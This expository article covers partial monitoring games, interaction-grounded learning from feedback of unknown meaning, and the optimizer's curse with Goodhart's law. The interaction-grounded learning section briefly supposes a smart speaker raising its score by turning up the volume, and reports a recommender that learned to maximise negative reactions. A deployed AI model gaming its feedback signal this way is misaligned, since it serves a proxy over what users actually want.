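The filter can compare its two labels because the answer to a question determines the difference between their losses. The general condition uses weights $v(k, \sigma)$, one for each action $k$ and each symbol $\sigma$ it can return. Actions $a$ and $b$ are *globally observable* if some choice of weights satisfies

$$L_{ai} - L_{bi} = \sum_{k} v(k, \Phi_{ki}) \quad \text{for every outcome } i.$$

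For each action, the sum includes only the weight of the symbol that the action would return under outcome $i$. For the labels "spam" and "not spam", the loss difference is $-1$ if the email is spam and $+1$ if it isn't. The equation holds if the two possible answers to a question have weights $-1$ and $+1$ and every other symbol has weight 0. If asking weren't an option, the right side would be the same for both outcomes, so no weights could satisfy the equation.

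The learner takes only one action per round, so it cannot compute the whole sum. It picks actions at random and divides each weight by the probability of the action that produced the symbol. A filter that asks 1% of the time records $-100$ or $+100$ when it asks and 0 otherwise. These records average to the true loss difference, but they are very noisy, and asking more often to reduce the noise costs money.

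The equation involves only differences in losses, and Lattimore and Szepesvári note that a game can be easy even when the learner cannot estimate the loss of each action. For example, the spam filter might run on a faulty server that sometimes adds 1 to the loss of all three actions, without any symbol showing when this happens. The filter can still find the best action, but it cannot determine how much it is losing.

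Even detailed feedback can miss the one distinction that matters. In *Partial monitoring*, Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013) describe a game with six outcomes, in which the first action has a loss of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 and the second has a loss of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1. The feedback identifies each of the first four outcomes but gives the same symbol for the fifth and sixth. Suppose the first outcome occurs 45% of the time and the shared symbol appears the other 55%. If the symbol always stands for the fifth outcome, the first action is better by 0.6 per round. If it always stands for the sixth, the second action is better by 0.5. The feedback is the same in both cases, so the learner can never tell them apart, and regret grows in proportion to $n$.

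The faster rate needs a stricter condition. Each action is best for some set of outcome frequencies, and two actions are *neighbours* if their sets share a border. The border must have the largest possible dimension, so touching at a corner is not enough when there are more than two outcomes. With $c = 1$, the labels "spam" and "not spam" are neighbours, and their border is at 50% spam. With $c = 0.3$, each label's only neighbour is asking. A pair of neighbours is *locally observable* if the equation can be satisfied with non-zero weights only on those two actions and any others that are optimal along their whole border. If every pair of neighbours is locally observable, a learner can settle every close decision using actions that are themselves close to optimal.

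### Four rates and nothing between them

These conditions sort every game with finitely many actions and outcomes into one of four classes. The numbers for a million rounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Condition | Minimax regret | A million rounds | Spam game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is always best | 0 | 0 | $c = 0$ |
| Easy | All neighbours locally observable | $\sqrt{n}$ | 1,000 | $0 < c \le 1/2$ |
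| Hard | All neighbours globally observable, some not locally | $n^{2/3}$ | 10,000 | $c > 1/2$ |
| Hopeless | Some neighbours not globally observable | $n$ | 1,000,000 | No option to ask |

No finite game has a rate such as $n^{0.6}$ or $n^{0.9}$. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) distinguishes easy games from hard ones by how much loss the learner must accept to get information, which is greater in hard games. The conditions, like the rank test for a hidden state, use linear algebra, so a designer can check them before the first round.

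The theorem took about seventeen years to complete. *Discrete Prediction Games with Arbitrary Feedback and Loss* (Piccolboni and Schindelhauer, 2001) proved that, depending on the game, a learner can either keep its regret to about $n^{3/4}$ or cannot avoid regret proportional to $n$. In 2006, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz lowered the first bound to $n^{2/3}$ and used label-efficient prediction to show that some games allow nothing better. They left open which games allow regret to grow more slowly.

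Antos and colleagues answered this for almost all games with two outcomes and named the four classes. In 2011, Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári extended the classification to any finite number of outcomes, when outcomes are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The 2013 paper by Bartók and colleagues (journal version 2014) also covers arbitrary sequences of outcomes, but excludes *degenerate* games, which include those with an action that can tie for best but is never the sole best.

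The spam filter with $c = 1/2$ is a degenerate game. Asking is optimal only when exactly half of the emails are spam, and even then it ties with the labels. It still makes the game easy, because it supplies information exactly where the two labels tie. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the theorem by including degenerate games, and corrected errors in the earlier proofs.

The pattern also holds beyond finite matrices. In the linear version of the problem, a hidden vector determines both losses and observations through known linear maps. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proves that the same four classes apply when the number of actions is finite, but leaves the classification open for continuous ranges of actions.

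### Setting a price

Dynamic pricing is a practical example of a hard game. A seller names a price to each customer, who has a private maximum and buys if the price is no higher. The seller sees only whether the customer bought. A refusal costs the seller a fixed amount, and a sale costs the difference between the customer's maximum and the price, so even a successful sale doesn't reveal its loss. With prices of £1, £2 and £3, and a cost of 2 for a refusal, the losses are:

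| Price | Customer would pay £1 | Would pay £2 | Would pay £3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| £2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| £3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The game is globally observable. The share of customers who buy at a given price is the share willing to pay at least that much, so trying all three prices reveals the whole distribution. The game is not locally observable, however, because the lowest and highest prices can tie for best while the middle one does worse.

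This happens when 44% of customers would pay at most £1, 8% would pay £2 and 48% would pay £3. The average loss is then 1.04 at either £1 or £3, but 1.36 at £2. If the share who would pay £3 stays at 48%, £1 becomes the best price when the £2 share falls to 4%, and £3 becomes the best when it rises to 12%. In every case all customers buy at £1 and 48% buy at £3, so the seller can never tell from sales at those two prices which is better. To find out how many customers would pay £2 but no more, the seller has to charge £2, a price it has good reason to think is bad.

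The 2013 paper shows that the problem persists with more prices. Every two prices are neighbours, but only consecutive pairs are locally observable.

A seller can also explore too much. The algorithm in the 2012 paper by Bartók and colleagues estimates the difference in loss between each pair of neighbouring actions, and drops an action once the estimates show with enough confidence that it is worse. If £1 and £3 tie exactly, the algorithm never drops either. If it kept charging £2 to compare them, its regret would grow in proportion to $n$, even though the answer would not affect its losses. It therefore limits actions taken only for information to roughly $t^{2/3}$ uses by round $t$.

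If the true distribution of demand stays away from the borders between neighbours that are not locally observable, the same algorithm's regret grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm needs no advance information about whether this condition holds. Bartók and colleagues tested it on a simulated market with five prices. It clearly beat FeedExp3, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer's older algorithm, when the distribution was far from those borders, and did slightly worse when it was close. The classification describes the worst case, so how hard a seller's problem actually is depends on its customers.

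The theorem holds for any sequence of outcomes an opponent chooses, as long as the opponent doesn't react to the learner's actions. It therefore doesn't cover a customer who notices the experiments and holds out for a lower price.

### What the rates leave out

The classification describes only how regret grows with the number of rounds. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) warns that the existing bounds for easy games include a constant that can be arbitrarily large, even for fixed numbers of actions and outcomes. This can matter in practice. In another of Bartók and colleagues' simulations, on an easy game with three actions and three outcomes, an algorithm called Balaton still had higher regret than FeedExp3 after ten million rounds, even though Balaton's proven rate was $\sqrt{n}$ (up to logarithmic factors) and FeedExp3's was the faster-growing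 $n^{2/3}$.

The word "hopeless" is slightly misleading too, because some learners do better than others even in hopeless games. In the spam game without questions, a filter that labels every message as spam can have a regret of $n$, while one that flips a coin never has an expected regret above $n/2$. Lattimore and Szepesvári list a finer measure of regret for such games as an open problem.

### Adding context

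A fixed action is a weak standard for a spam filter, since it gives every email the same label. In *contextual* partial monitoring, the learner sees some information before it acts, such as the text of the email, and the probability of each outcome depends on that context. Regret compares the learner with the best action for each context. To do well, the learner has to learn how outcomes depend on context from symbols that only partly reveal the outcomes.

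Until recently, the efficient methods for this problem worked only if the relationship had a restricted form, such as a generalised linear model. A more flexible method had the right rates in theory, but in each round it had to solve an optimisation problem with no known efficient solution. In October 2026, Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues presented what they believe are the first efficient algorithms for general prediction models (*Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*).

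A regression model, trained on past contexts, actions and symbols, predicts the probability of each outcome. The algorithm uses $L$ to turn these predictions into expected losses, then chooses an action at random. In hard games it usually takes the action that looks best, and with a small probability picks uniformly from all the actions. In easy games it gives each inferior action a probability of

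$$p_a = \frac{1}{k + \kappa\,(\hat{\ell}_a - \hat{\ell}_b)},$$

where $k$ is the number of actions, $\hat{\ell}_a$ is the action's predicted loss, $\hat{\ell}_b$ is the lowest predicted loss and $\kappa$ controls how quickly exploration falls off. (Actions that can never be the sole best choice get no probability.) With three actions and $\kappa = 100$, an action that looks worse by 0.1 has a probability of about 8%, and one that looks worse by 0.5 has about 2%. The remaining probability goes to the action that looks best.

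Balagopalan and colleagues prove regret bounds of order $n^{2/3}$ for hard games and $\sqrt{n}$ for easy ones, multiplied by factors that depend on the game and on the accuracy of the regression. The model has to predict the symbols well but doesn't need to recover the outcomes exactly, because observability ensures the symbols contain enough information to compare the actions.

The proof assumes that the learner's class of models contains the true relationship between contexts and outcomes, which is the realizability condition again. Contexts may be arbitrary, but given a context, the outcome must be random and independent of the learner's random choice. The matrices must be known and the same for every context. The game must be globally observable, with no degenerate actions and no two actions with identical losses, although Balagopalan and colleagues conjecture that their method for easy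 games could handle degenerate actions with minor changes.

In one of their experiments, a service runs two language models, a cheap weak one and an expensive strong one. It can send the user the weak model's answer, which reveals nothing about whether the answer was right, or take a loss of 1 to consult the strong model and see whether the two agree. Sending a wrong answer incurred a loss of between 1.8 and 3.3, depending on the setting. This has the same structure as the "apple tasting" game, in which an orchard can check an apple only by biting into it and so losing the sale. Antos and colleagues classify that game as easy.

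The test used 12,648 stored responses to yes-or-no questions from two older models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B-Chat. At the error penalties tested, the new algorithm had a lower average total loss than CBPSide, an earlier method based on confidence intervals. A method that explores first and then commits was competitive despite its worse theoretical rate. Balagopalan and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data. They tuned every method separately for each setting with hindsight knowledge of the losses, which a working service would not have. Both this experiment and their second, on simulated spam filtering, used easy games, so neither tests the rule for hard games.

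The routing experiment also depends on its choice of $L$, which treats the strong model's answer as correct. The algorithm therefore minimises disagreement with the strong model plus the cost of consulting it. When the strong model is wrong, a correct answer from the weak model counts as an error. Low regret in this game means accurate answers only to the extent that the strong model is accurate, and the algorithm cannot learn how accurate that is from any symbol in $\Phi$.

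## Learning from feedback whose meaning is unknown

The spam filter was given the meaning of every symbol, but devices that learn from people often aren't. Suppose a new smart speaker has to learn what its owner wants, but she never rates its responses and reacts only with words and noises of her own. The speaker could use the meanings of her reactions to learn which responses were right, or use the right responses to learn what her reactions meant, but it starts with neither piece of information.

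*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) named this problem and defined it formally. In each round the learner sees a context $x$, such as a spoken request and the time of day, and picks an action $a$ from $K$ options. The environment generates a reward $r$, which is 1 if the action was right and 0 if it was wrong, but the learner sees only feedback $y$, such as a recording of the owner's reaction. The target is $V(\pi)$, the average reward of the learner's policy $\pi$. The paper's other examples include a robot that learns a person's gestures and a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's control signals.

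### Two owners who produce the same data

Without some assumption that links feedback to reward, no algorithm can solve this problem. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) begin their argument with feedback that merely repeats the context and the action, so that $y = (x, a)$. If context and action together determine the reward, anyone who knew the rule could work out $r$ from $y$ without error. But the learner already has $x$ and $a$, so $y$ adds no information. If an algorithm finds the best policy in one such environment, and the rewards are then changed so that a different policy is best, the algorithm still receives the same data. It therefore chooses the same policy, which is no longer the best.

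Even feedback that depends on the reward can have the same defect. Suppose the speaker can play music or read the news, and the owner always answers "zib" or "vop".

| | Owner A | Owner B |
|---|---|---|
| Wants in the morning | Music | News |
| Wants in the evening | News | Music |
| Says when pleased | "zib" | "vop" |
| Says when displeased | "vop" | "zib" |

If the speaker plays music in the morning, Owner A says "zib" because she is pleased and Owner B says "zib" because she is not. The other three combinations of time and action work the same way, so the two owners always give identical feedback, and the reward is not identifiable from it. The speaker must therefore behave the same way with both owners. Since whatever pleases one displeases the other, it cannot guarantee being right more than half the time.

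The twin has to swap both the rewards and the meanings of the reactions. The 2022 paper's version of the example swaps the rewards but leaves the distribution of feedback given reward unchanged, so the data would not match. A similar argument applies to agents whose reward signal may be corrupted.

### What conditional independence provides

Xie and colleagues assumed in 2021 that $y$ depends on $x$ and $a$ only through $r$, so $P(y \mid x, a, r) = P(y \mid r)$. This is *conditional independence* of the feedback given the reward. The owner's reaction when pleased must not depend on the hour or on what the speaker did to please her. Her reaction can still be noisy, so she might say "zib" 80% of the time when pleased and 10% of the time when displeased.

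Their algorithm searches for a policy $\pi$ and a *decoder* $\psi$ together. The decoder estimates the probability that each reaction signals approval. A policy's decoded value, $V(\pi, \psi)$, is the average of these estimates under that policy. The algorithm maximises the improvement in decoded value over a policy $\pi_{\text{bad}}$ that the designer knows to be bad, usually one that picks actions at random. Maximising the decoded value alone would be useless, because a decoder that assigns every reaction a probability of 1 gives every policy a perfect score.

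A policy that is right a fraction $V(\pi)$ of the time has a decoded value of

$$V(\pi)\,E[\psi(y) \mid r=1] + (1 - V(\pi))\,E[\psi(y) \mid r=0].$$

Conditional independence is what allows the two expectations to be the same for every policy. Subtracting the matching expression for the bad policy gives

$$V(\pi,\psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi) = \big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta\psi,$$

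where $\Delta\psi = E[\psi(y) \mid r=1] - E[\psi(y) \mid r=0]$ measures how well the decoder separates approval from disapproval. The decoder that approves of everything has a $\Delta\psi$ of 0, so it no longer scores well. For the noisy owner, a decoder that reads "zib" as approval has a $\Delta\psi$ of 0.7. Each policy's measured advantage over random choice is then 70% of its true advantage, and the ranking of policies is correct even though the decoder makes mistakes.

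If the owner also said "zib" to loud music she didn't want, the speaker could raise its score by turning up the volume. The conditional independence assumption rules this out, but it also determines what the speaker pursues. If her reactions depended only on whether the volume was comfortable, comfort would satisfy the assumption in place of $r$, and the algorithm would maximise comfort. The designer couldn't detect this from the feedback, and so has to be right about what people are reacting to.

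### Telling good from bad

Conditional independence holds for both Owner A and Owner B, so it cannot be enough. The product in the last equation is also positive when both factors are negative, which happens when a reversed decoder is paired with a policy that is worse than random. A further condition must make the correct pair score higher than the reversed one.

Suppose exactly one of the $K$ options is right in each context and the reactions are clear. Random choice is right $1/K$ of the time. The best policy with the correct decoder scores $1 - 1/K$, and an always-wrong policy with the reversed decoder scores $1/K$. With two options both pairs score 0.5, which is the deadlock between the two owners. With ten options the correct pair scores 0.9 and the reversed pair 0.1. The designer's knowledge that random actions usually fail breaks the symmetry.

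That knowledge has to be correct. Suppose an owner likes nine of the ten songs the speaker can play. Random choice then has a value of 0.9, so the correct pair scores only 0.1, while the reversed pair scores 0.9. The algorithm will therefore treat complaints as praise and play the one song she dislikes.

With two options, a designer could break the tie by supplying a policy, other than random choice, that is known to be bad. If exactly one option is right each time, though, this comes close to supplying the answer, because doing the opposite of a bad policy is a good policy.

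A learner cannot always succeed by sorting the reactions into groups and then finding out which group is the good one. Xie and colleagues constructed ten environments in which this method fails. In environment 3, for instance, a right answer produces an image of a 3, and a wrong answer produces an image of one of the other nine digits with equal probability. If the learner picks at random among ten options, every digit appears 10% of the time in all ten environments, so grouping the images doesn't show which digit means approval. The joint search succeeds because it also uses the contexts and actions. In environment 3, some policy can make a 3 appear every time, but no policy can make a 4 appear more than one time in nine.

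Their online algorithm, E2G, begins with only random actions, because with little data the reversed pair can score higher by chance, and acting on it would mean choosing the worst options. The true score of a reversed pair can never exceed $V(\pi_{\text{bad}})$, so once the best measured score exceeds that value by more than the sampling error, the decoder must be the right way round. E2G then alternates random actions with longer and longer runs of its best policy. Its regret over $n$ rounds is of order $n^{2/3}$, the same rate as in hard partial-monitoring games, with a constant that grows as the feedback becomes noisier.

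### A test with handwritten digits

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The context was an image of a digit, and the action was a guess from 0 to 9. The feedback was another image, showing a 1 if the guess was right and a 0 if it was wrong. After 60,000 random guesses, the learned policy classified 82.2% of digits correctly. A learner told after each guess whether it was right reached 85.6%, and one trained on the correct labels reached 90.6%. All three used linear models, and the first two results had standard deviations of more than four percentage points across 16 runs. Not knowing what the feedback meant therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but this feedback was about as clear as it could be.

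Noise makes the problem much harder. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, replaced 10% to 30% of the feedback images with others. Some replacements depended on the digit or the guess, so a 1 could appear after a wrong answer. Their method treats conditional independence as an objective instead of an assumption. It looks for a decoder that minimizes the mutual information between the feedback and the context and action, given the decoded reward. A second term in the objective rules out trivial decoders. The method performed clearly better than the 2021 method at every noise level, but 10% noise lowered its accuracy from 82% to between 65% and 74%, depending on the kind of noise, and results varied widely between runs. It still needs a policy with a known low reward, because a decoder and its reverse satisfy the objective equally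 well.

### Feedback that includes the action

In many applications, the feedback inevitably depends on the action. Suppose a device tries to guess which number a person is imagining and displays the guess. A recording of the person's brain activity will reflect both the number on the screen and her judgement of whether it is right. Xie and colleagues therefore weakened the assumption in 2022 to let feedback depend on the action in any way, as long as it does not depend on the context given the action and the reward.

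The original objective can fail badly under the weaker assumption. Suppose there are ten possible numbers, and the feedback is the guessed digit if the guess is wrong and the next digit up if it is right (with 9 followed by 0). A device that is always right receives every digit equally often, exactly as a random device does, so its score is 0 with any decoder. A device that always guesses 3, and reads a 3 as approval, sees a 3 in 90% of rounds, compared with 10% under random guessing. It scores 0.8, although it is right only a tenth of the time. (The 2022 paper makes the same point with a different decoder, for which it prints a score of 0.9. That pairing actually scores 0, but the conclusion stands.)

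The remedy is to treat each action separately. Consider only the rounds in which the device displayed a 7. The algorithm looks for a function $f$ of the context and a decoder $\psi$ of the feedback that vary together as strongly as possible. Once the action is fixed, context and feedback can be related only through the reward, and the covariance works out as

$$\rho(1-\rho)\,(f_1 - f_0)(\psi_1 - \psi_0),$$

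where $\rho$ is how often 7 was right and the subscripts mark averages over rounds with a reward of 1 or 0. The covariance is largest when both functions separate right from wrong as sharply as the available models allow. This requires the reward for displaying a 7 to vary with the context, since otherwise $f$ has nothing to predict.

Reversing both functions leaves the covariance unchanged, so the algorithm could learn the correct decoder for 7 and a reversed one for 8. To break this symmetry for each action, the designer must know whether that action is right more or less than half the time under some reference policy. If there are three numbers and the decoder implies that a random display of 7 was right two thirds of the time, the algorithm reverses the decoder.

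Xie and colleagues ran two sets of experiments. One used classification problems from OpenML, a public repository, with at least three labels in each and no label covering more than half the examples. The feedback was the pair $(a, r)$, so it included the reward, but the learner didn't know which number was the reward or which of its values was good. The other set had 666 trials and simulated brain scans of a person imagining 7, 8 or 9, using software based on real scans. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

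| Task | Learner that sees the reward | 2021 method | 2022 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 OpenML datasets | 58.0 | 15.7 | 35.7 |
| The 83 with at least 70,000 examples | 58.4 | 11.9 | 50.1 |
| Simulated scans, 1% noise | – | 32.6 | 89.1 |
| Simulated scans, 5% noise | – | 33.8 | 76.6 |
| Simulated scans, 10% noise | – | 33.3 | 64.3 |

On the OpenML problems, the 2021 method did worse than always giving the same label, which was right in 25.3% of cases across the 271 datasets. On the scans, it did no better than chance. The 2022 method did far better on both but needed large datasets to approach the performance of the learner that saw the reward.

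### Users who react differently

A service with many customers has the opposite difficulty, because the meaning of a reaction depends on the person. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) studied recommender systems, which usually treat a click as a sign of satisfaction. They cite a study of online news in which readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. They assume that $y$ is independent of $a$ given $x$ and $r$, where $x$ now includes the user's identity. Each user has to react consistently to everything she likes, but habits can vary between users, so Owner A and Owner B could both be customers.

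What "zib" means for one user then doesn't show what it means for another, so comparing average reactions across contexts no longer works. Maghakian and colleagues instead train a model to guess which action the system took from the user and her reaction. The reaction depends on the action only through the reward, so if it helps the model guess the action, it must carry information about the reward. Suppose the system picks one of ten items at random and the user likes exactly one. If she is pleased, the system must have picked the item she likes, so that item's probability rises from 10% to 100%. If she is displeased, the other nine each have a probability of about 11%. The algorithm infers a reward whenever the reaction more than doubles the probability of the action taken.

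As before, the inference depends on approval being rare. On data from a working recommender, the algorithm sometimes learned to maximise obviously negative reactions. Maghakian and colleagues explain that people ignore most of what they see, so strong dislike can be as rare as strong approval, and an algorithm with only two reward levels cannot distinguish them. The researchers added a third level for indifference. The designer also has to specify some definitely negative reactions to separate the two extremes, so the algorithm no longer has to infer the meaning of every reaction.

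Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, gave the first regret guarantee for users who react differently from one another, again of order $n^{2/3}$. They return to two reward levels. In every context, the expected rewards of the $K$ options must add up to at most $\alpha$, for some $\alpha$ below $K/2$, and the best option's expected reward must exceed $\alpha/(K-\alpha)$. With ten options and an $\alpha$ of 2, the best option has to succeed more than a quarter of the time.

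They also replaced the sharp threshold with a gradual ramp, because near a sharp threshold a tiny error in the estimated probability can change the inferred reward from 0 to 1. If the probabilities are exact, the inferred reward never exceeds the true reward, and the two are equal for the best action. The policy with the highest inferred reward is therefore also the best policy.

In their version of the digit test, a right guess returned an image of the digit after the correct one, and a wrong guess returned an image of the digit before it. An image of a 5 could mean "right" for a 4 and "wrong" for a 6. The better of their two algorithms reached 90.3% accuracy with the ramp and 89.4% with the sharp threshold, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. That algorithm used neural networks, so its accuracy isn't comparable with that of the linear models in 2021.

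A second test used written reactions to a chatbot's answers. For each of 20,000 questions, the learner chose among one good answer, written by a large language model, and four poor ones from a much smaller model. The large model also wrote the user's reactions, with instructions to sound satisfied or dissatisfied. The learner's true reward rose as it learned. However, the learner was built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model already trained on a great deal of English, so the reactions were far more familiar to it than "zib" and "vop" would be.

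### Reactions that come only at the end

Research since then has moved towards conversations. In 2025, Xu and colleagues proved regret bounds for learning from feedback in natural language, assuming that the learner has a reliable way to verify signals, according to *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 paper covers tasks with several steps, in which the user reacts only to the final result. For example, an assistant might ask a clarifying question before it books a table.

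The algorithm first learns how to reach each final state that it can reach reasonably often, then takes random actions there to learn what the feedback means. This extra exploration raises the proven regret bound to order $n^{3/4}$. In a simulated three-step task where one of two contexts reversed the meaning of the feedback, the average reward approached 0.7, out of a best possible 0.729. In two-turn dialogues about restaurant and cinema bookings, where a language model had written the wrong options, it reached 0.95 out of 1.

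Interactions with several steps also create a new gap in what feedback can reveal. If the assistant has misunderstood the request so completely that every possible reply is equally bad, the user's reaction doesn't help to identify which reply it chose, so the method cannot decode the reaction. The same would happen if every reply were equally good, so the assistant cannot learn whether to avoid that state or seek it out. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the designer to specify the expected reward of all such states in advance, and they suggest assigning 0 to failures such as a generic "I don't know".

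## Choosing the option with the best estimated value

A smart speaker can learn from thousands of reactions, but many decisions allow only one attempt. For example, a foundation may have money for only one of 100 research projects. Its analysts estimate the value of each project, and the directors fund the one with the highest estimate. The speaker isn't told what a reaction means, but the directors know that each estimate $M$ is the project's true value $G$ plus an error $\xi$. They still can't tell how much of a particular estimate is error, and choosing the highest favours projects whose errors happen to be large and positive.

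### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimates are then unbiased, meaning that if the analysts repeated their study of one project many times, the results would average out to its true value. The table gives the average outcome of funding the project with the highest estimate.

| Projects | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
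|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

When the directors choose from 100 projects, they expect a value of 3.5 and get 1.8. Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006) gave this disappointment its name. The proxy overstates the result by a factor of two, but selecting on it still helps a great deal. A project picked at random would be worth 0 on average, so choosing by the estimates gains about 71% of what perfect information would.

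The curse doesn't depend on normal distributions. Let $w$ be the project with the highest estimate and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then $M_w \ge M_b$ and $G_w \le G_b$, so

$$G_w - M_w \le G_b - M_b.$$

The right side averages zero, because the true values alone determine which project is $b$, and the estimate of $b$ is unbiased. The left side therefore averages zero or less, even if the errors are correlated.

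The average disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.85. If the true values are 1 apart, it falls to 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, it falls to 0.07, and the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

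### Correcting the estimates

An unbiased estimate answers the wrong question for the directors. It is right on average across repeated studies of one project, but they need to know the average true value of all the projects that would receive a given estimate. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes at length, is to treat each estimate as evidence, combine it with a prior by Bayes' rule and choose by the resulting average. If true values have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_G^2$, and errors have variance $\sigma_\xi^2$, with both normal, then

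$$E[G \mid M] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\xi^2}\,(M - \mu).$$

Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls every estimate towards the mean. The fraction plays the same role as the Kalman gain. For the foundation it is one half, so the winning project's estimate falls from 3.5 to 1.8, which is what the project is worth on average.

Halving every estimate doesn't change their order, so the directors fund the same project as before. The correction still matters if they can also choose to fund nothing. Suppose a project costs 2.5 in the same units. The winner's raw estimate of 3.5 suggests a gain of 1, but funding it would lose 0.7 on average.

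When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction also changes which project ranks first. Suppose half of the 100 projects have a pilot study behind them, with an error variance of 0.25, and the other half rest on guesswork, with an error variance of 4. The shrinkage factors are 0.8 and 0.2, so a well-studied project with an estimate of 2 is worth 1.6 on average, but a speculative one with an estimate of 5 is worth only 1. Directors who go by the raw estimates will nearly always fund a speculative project, with an average true value of about 1.0. If they shrink the estimates first, the average true value of the project they fund rises to about 2.0.

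This correction requires the right prior and the right model of the errors. If the directors thought the true values had a variance of 3 instead of 1, they would multiply their estimates by three quarters instead of a half, and the winner would still fall short of their corrected estimate by 0.9. One of Muehlhauser's readers complained that the method may only mask old mistakes, since the corrected figures rest on further estimates. Others asked where the prior should come from.

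Part of the answer is that a set of estimates contains evidence about its own prior. Another reader described ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label that reads 50. Each of the other nine labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The dice alone would give these labels a variance of 66.5, and their actual variance is 71.5, so the contents seem to differ very little. Attributing the remaining 5 to the contents gives a shrinkage factor of 0.07, which shrinks the label of 60 towards the average of 48.6, to 49.4. The reliable box is therefore slightly better. Each of the other nine actually held 45 coins. If the labels had ranged from 10 to 900, the same calculation would have favoured the box with the highest label.

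This is a simple form of hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistical modelling blog, attributes the method to Smith and Winkler. The choice of prior remains a practical concern. Mudd et al. (2025) study companies that run many online experiments and use the same data both to pick the winning changes and to measure their effects. They add a shrinkage factor for each experiment to make the results less sensitive to the prior.

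Comparing the estimates cannot reveal an error that they all share. If every analyst's estimate is 1 too high, the ranking is still correct, but the forecast is too high.

### How strong selection interacts with the tail of the error

In the table above, the winner's true value keeps rising as the number of projects grows. Whether it does so depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

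To see why, suppose half of the projects are good, with a true value of 1, and half are worthless, with a true value of 0. The foundation considers only projects whose estimate is at least $m$. A good project qualifies if its error is at least $m-1$, and a worthless one if its error is at least $m$. The percentage of good projects among those that qualify therefore depends on how much rarer errors of at least $m$ are than errors of at least $m-1$. The table gives this percentage for three kinds of error: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with a mean of 1, and a power law in which the error is at least 1 and exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$.

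| Threshold $m$ | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, each extra unit of error is rarer by a larger factor than the last, so raising the threshold increasingly favours good projects. With exponential errors, each extra unit is rarer by the same factor, so raising the threshold doesn't change how strongly it favours good projects. With power-law errors, an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so good projects have hardly any advantage at high thresholds, and the projects that qualify are barely better than a random sample.

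El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved results of this kind in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, for goal values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the average goal value rises to a plateau as selection gets stronger. With power-law errors, it eventually falls back towards its value without selection.

The Bayesian correction preserves the ranking when errors are normal and equally noisy, but it can reverse the ranking when errors follow the thick-tailed power law. In the example, a project with an estimate of exactly 2 has a 94% chance of being good, and one with an estimate of 10 has a 60% chance. Directors who knew the error's distribution would fund the first project over the second.

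Even when the proxy correlates highly with the goal across all the options, selecting too strictly may be counterproductive. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest going no further than the top $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of options, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. This rule is only a rough guide, because the goal's own tail matters too. If the goal also follows a power law and its tail is thicker than the error's, very high scores mostly reflect very high true values, and the correlation among them approaches 1. Even if the error has the thicker tail, the harm may begin only at much stricter selection than the rule suggests. In one of their examples, it begins at about the top 1 in 4 million instead of the top 1 in 256.

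### Errors that depend on the target

So far the error has been independent of the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. It also adds a category, *benign*, for a case from the earlier work. With normal distributions, the goal rises without limit even though the correlation between proxy and goal among top scores goes to zero. The paper calls Goodhart's law *weak* if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum and *strong* if selection drives the goal to its minimum.

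For normal distributions, let the goal have variance $a$, the error variance $b$, and the two together covariance $c$. When the threshold $m$ is high, the average goal value of the options above it is approximately

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

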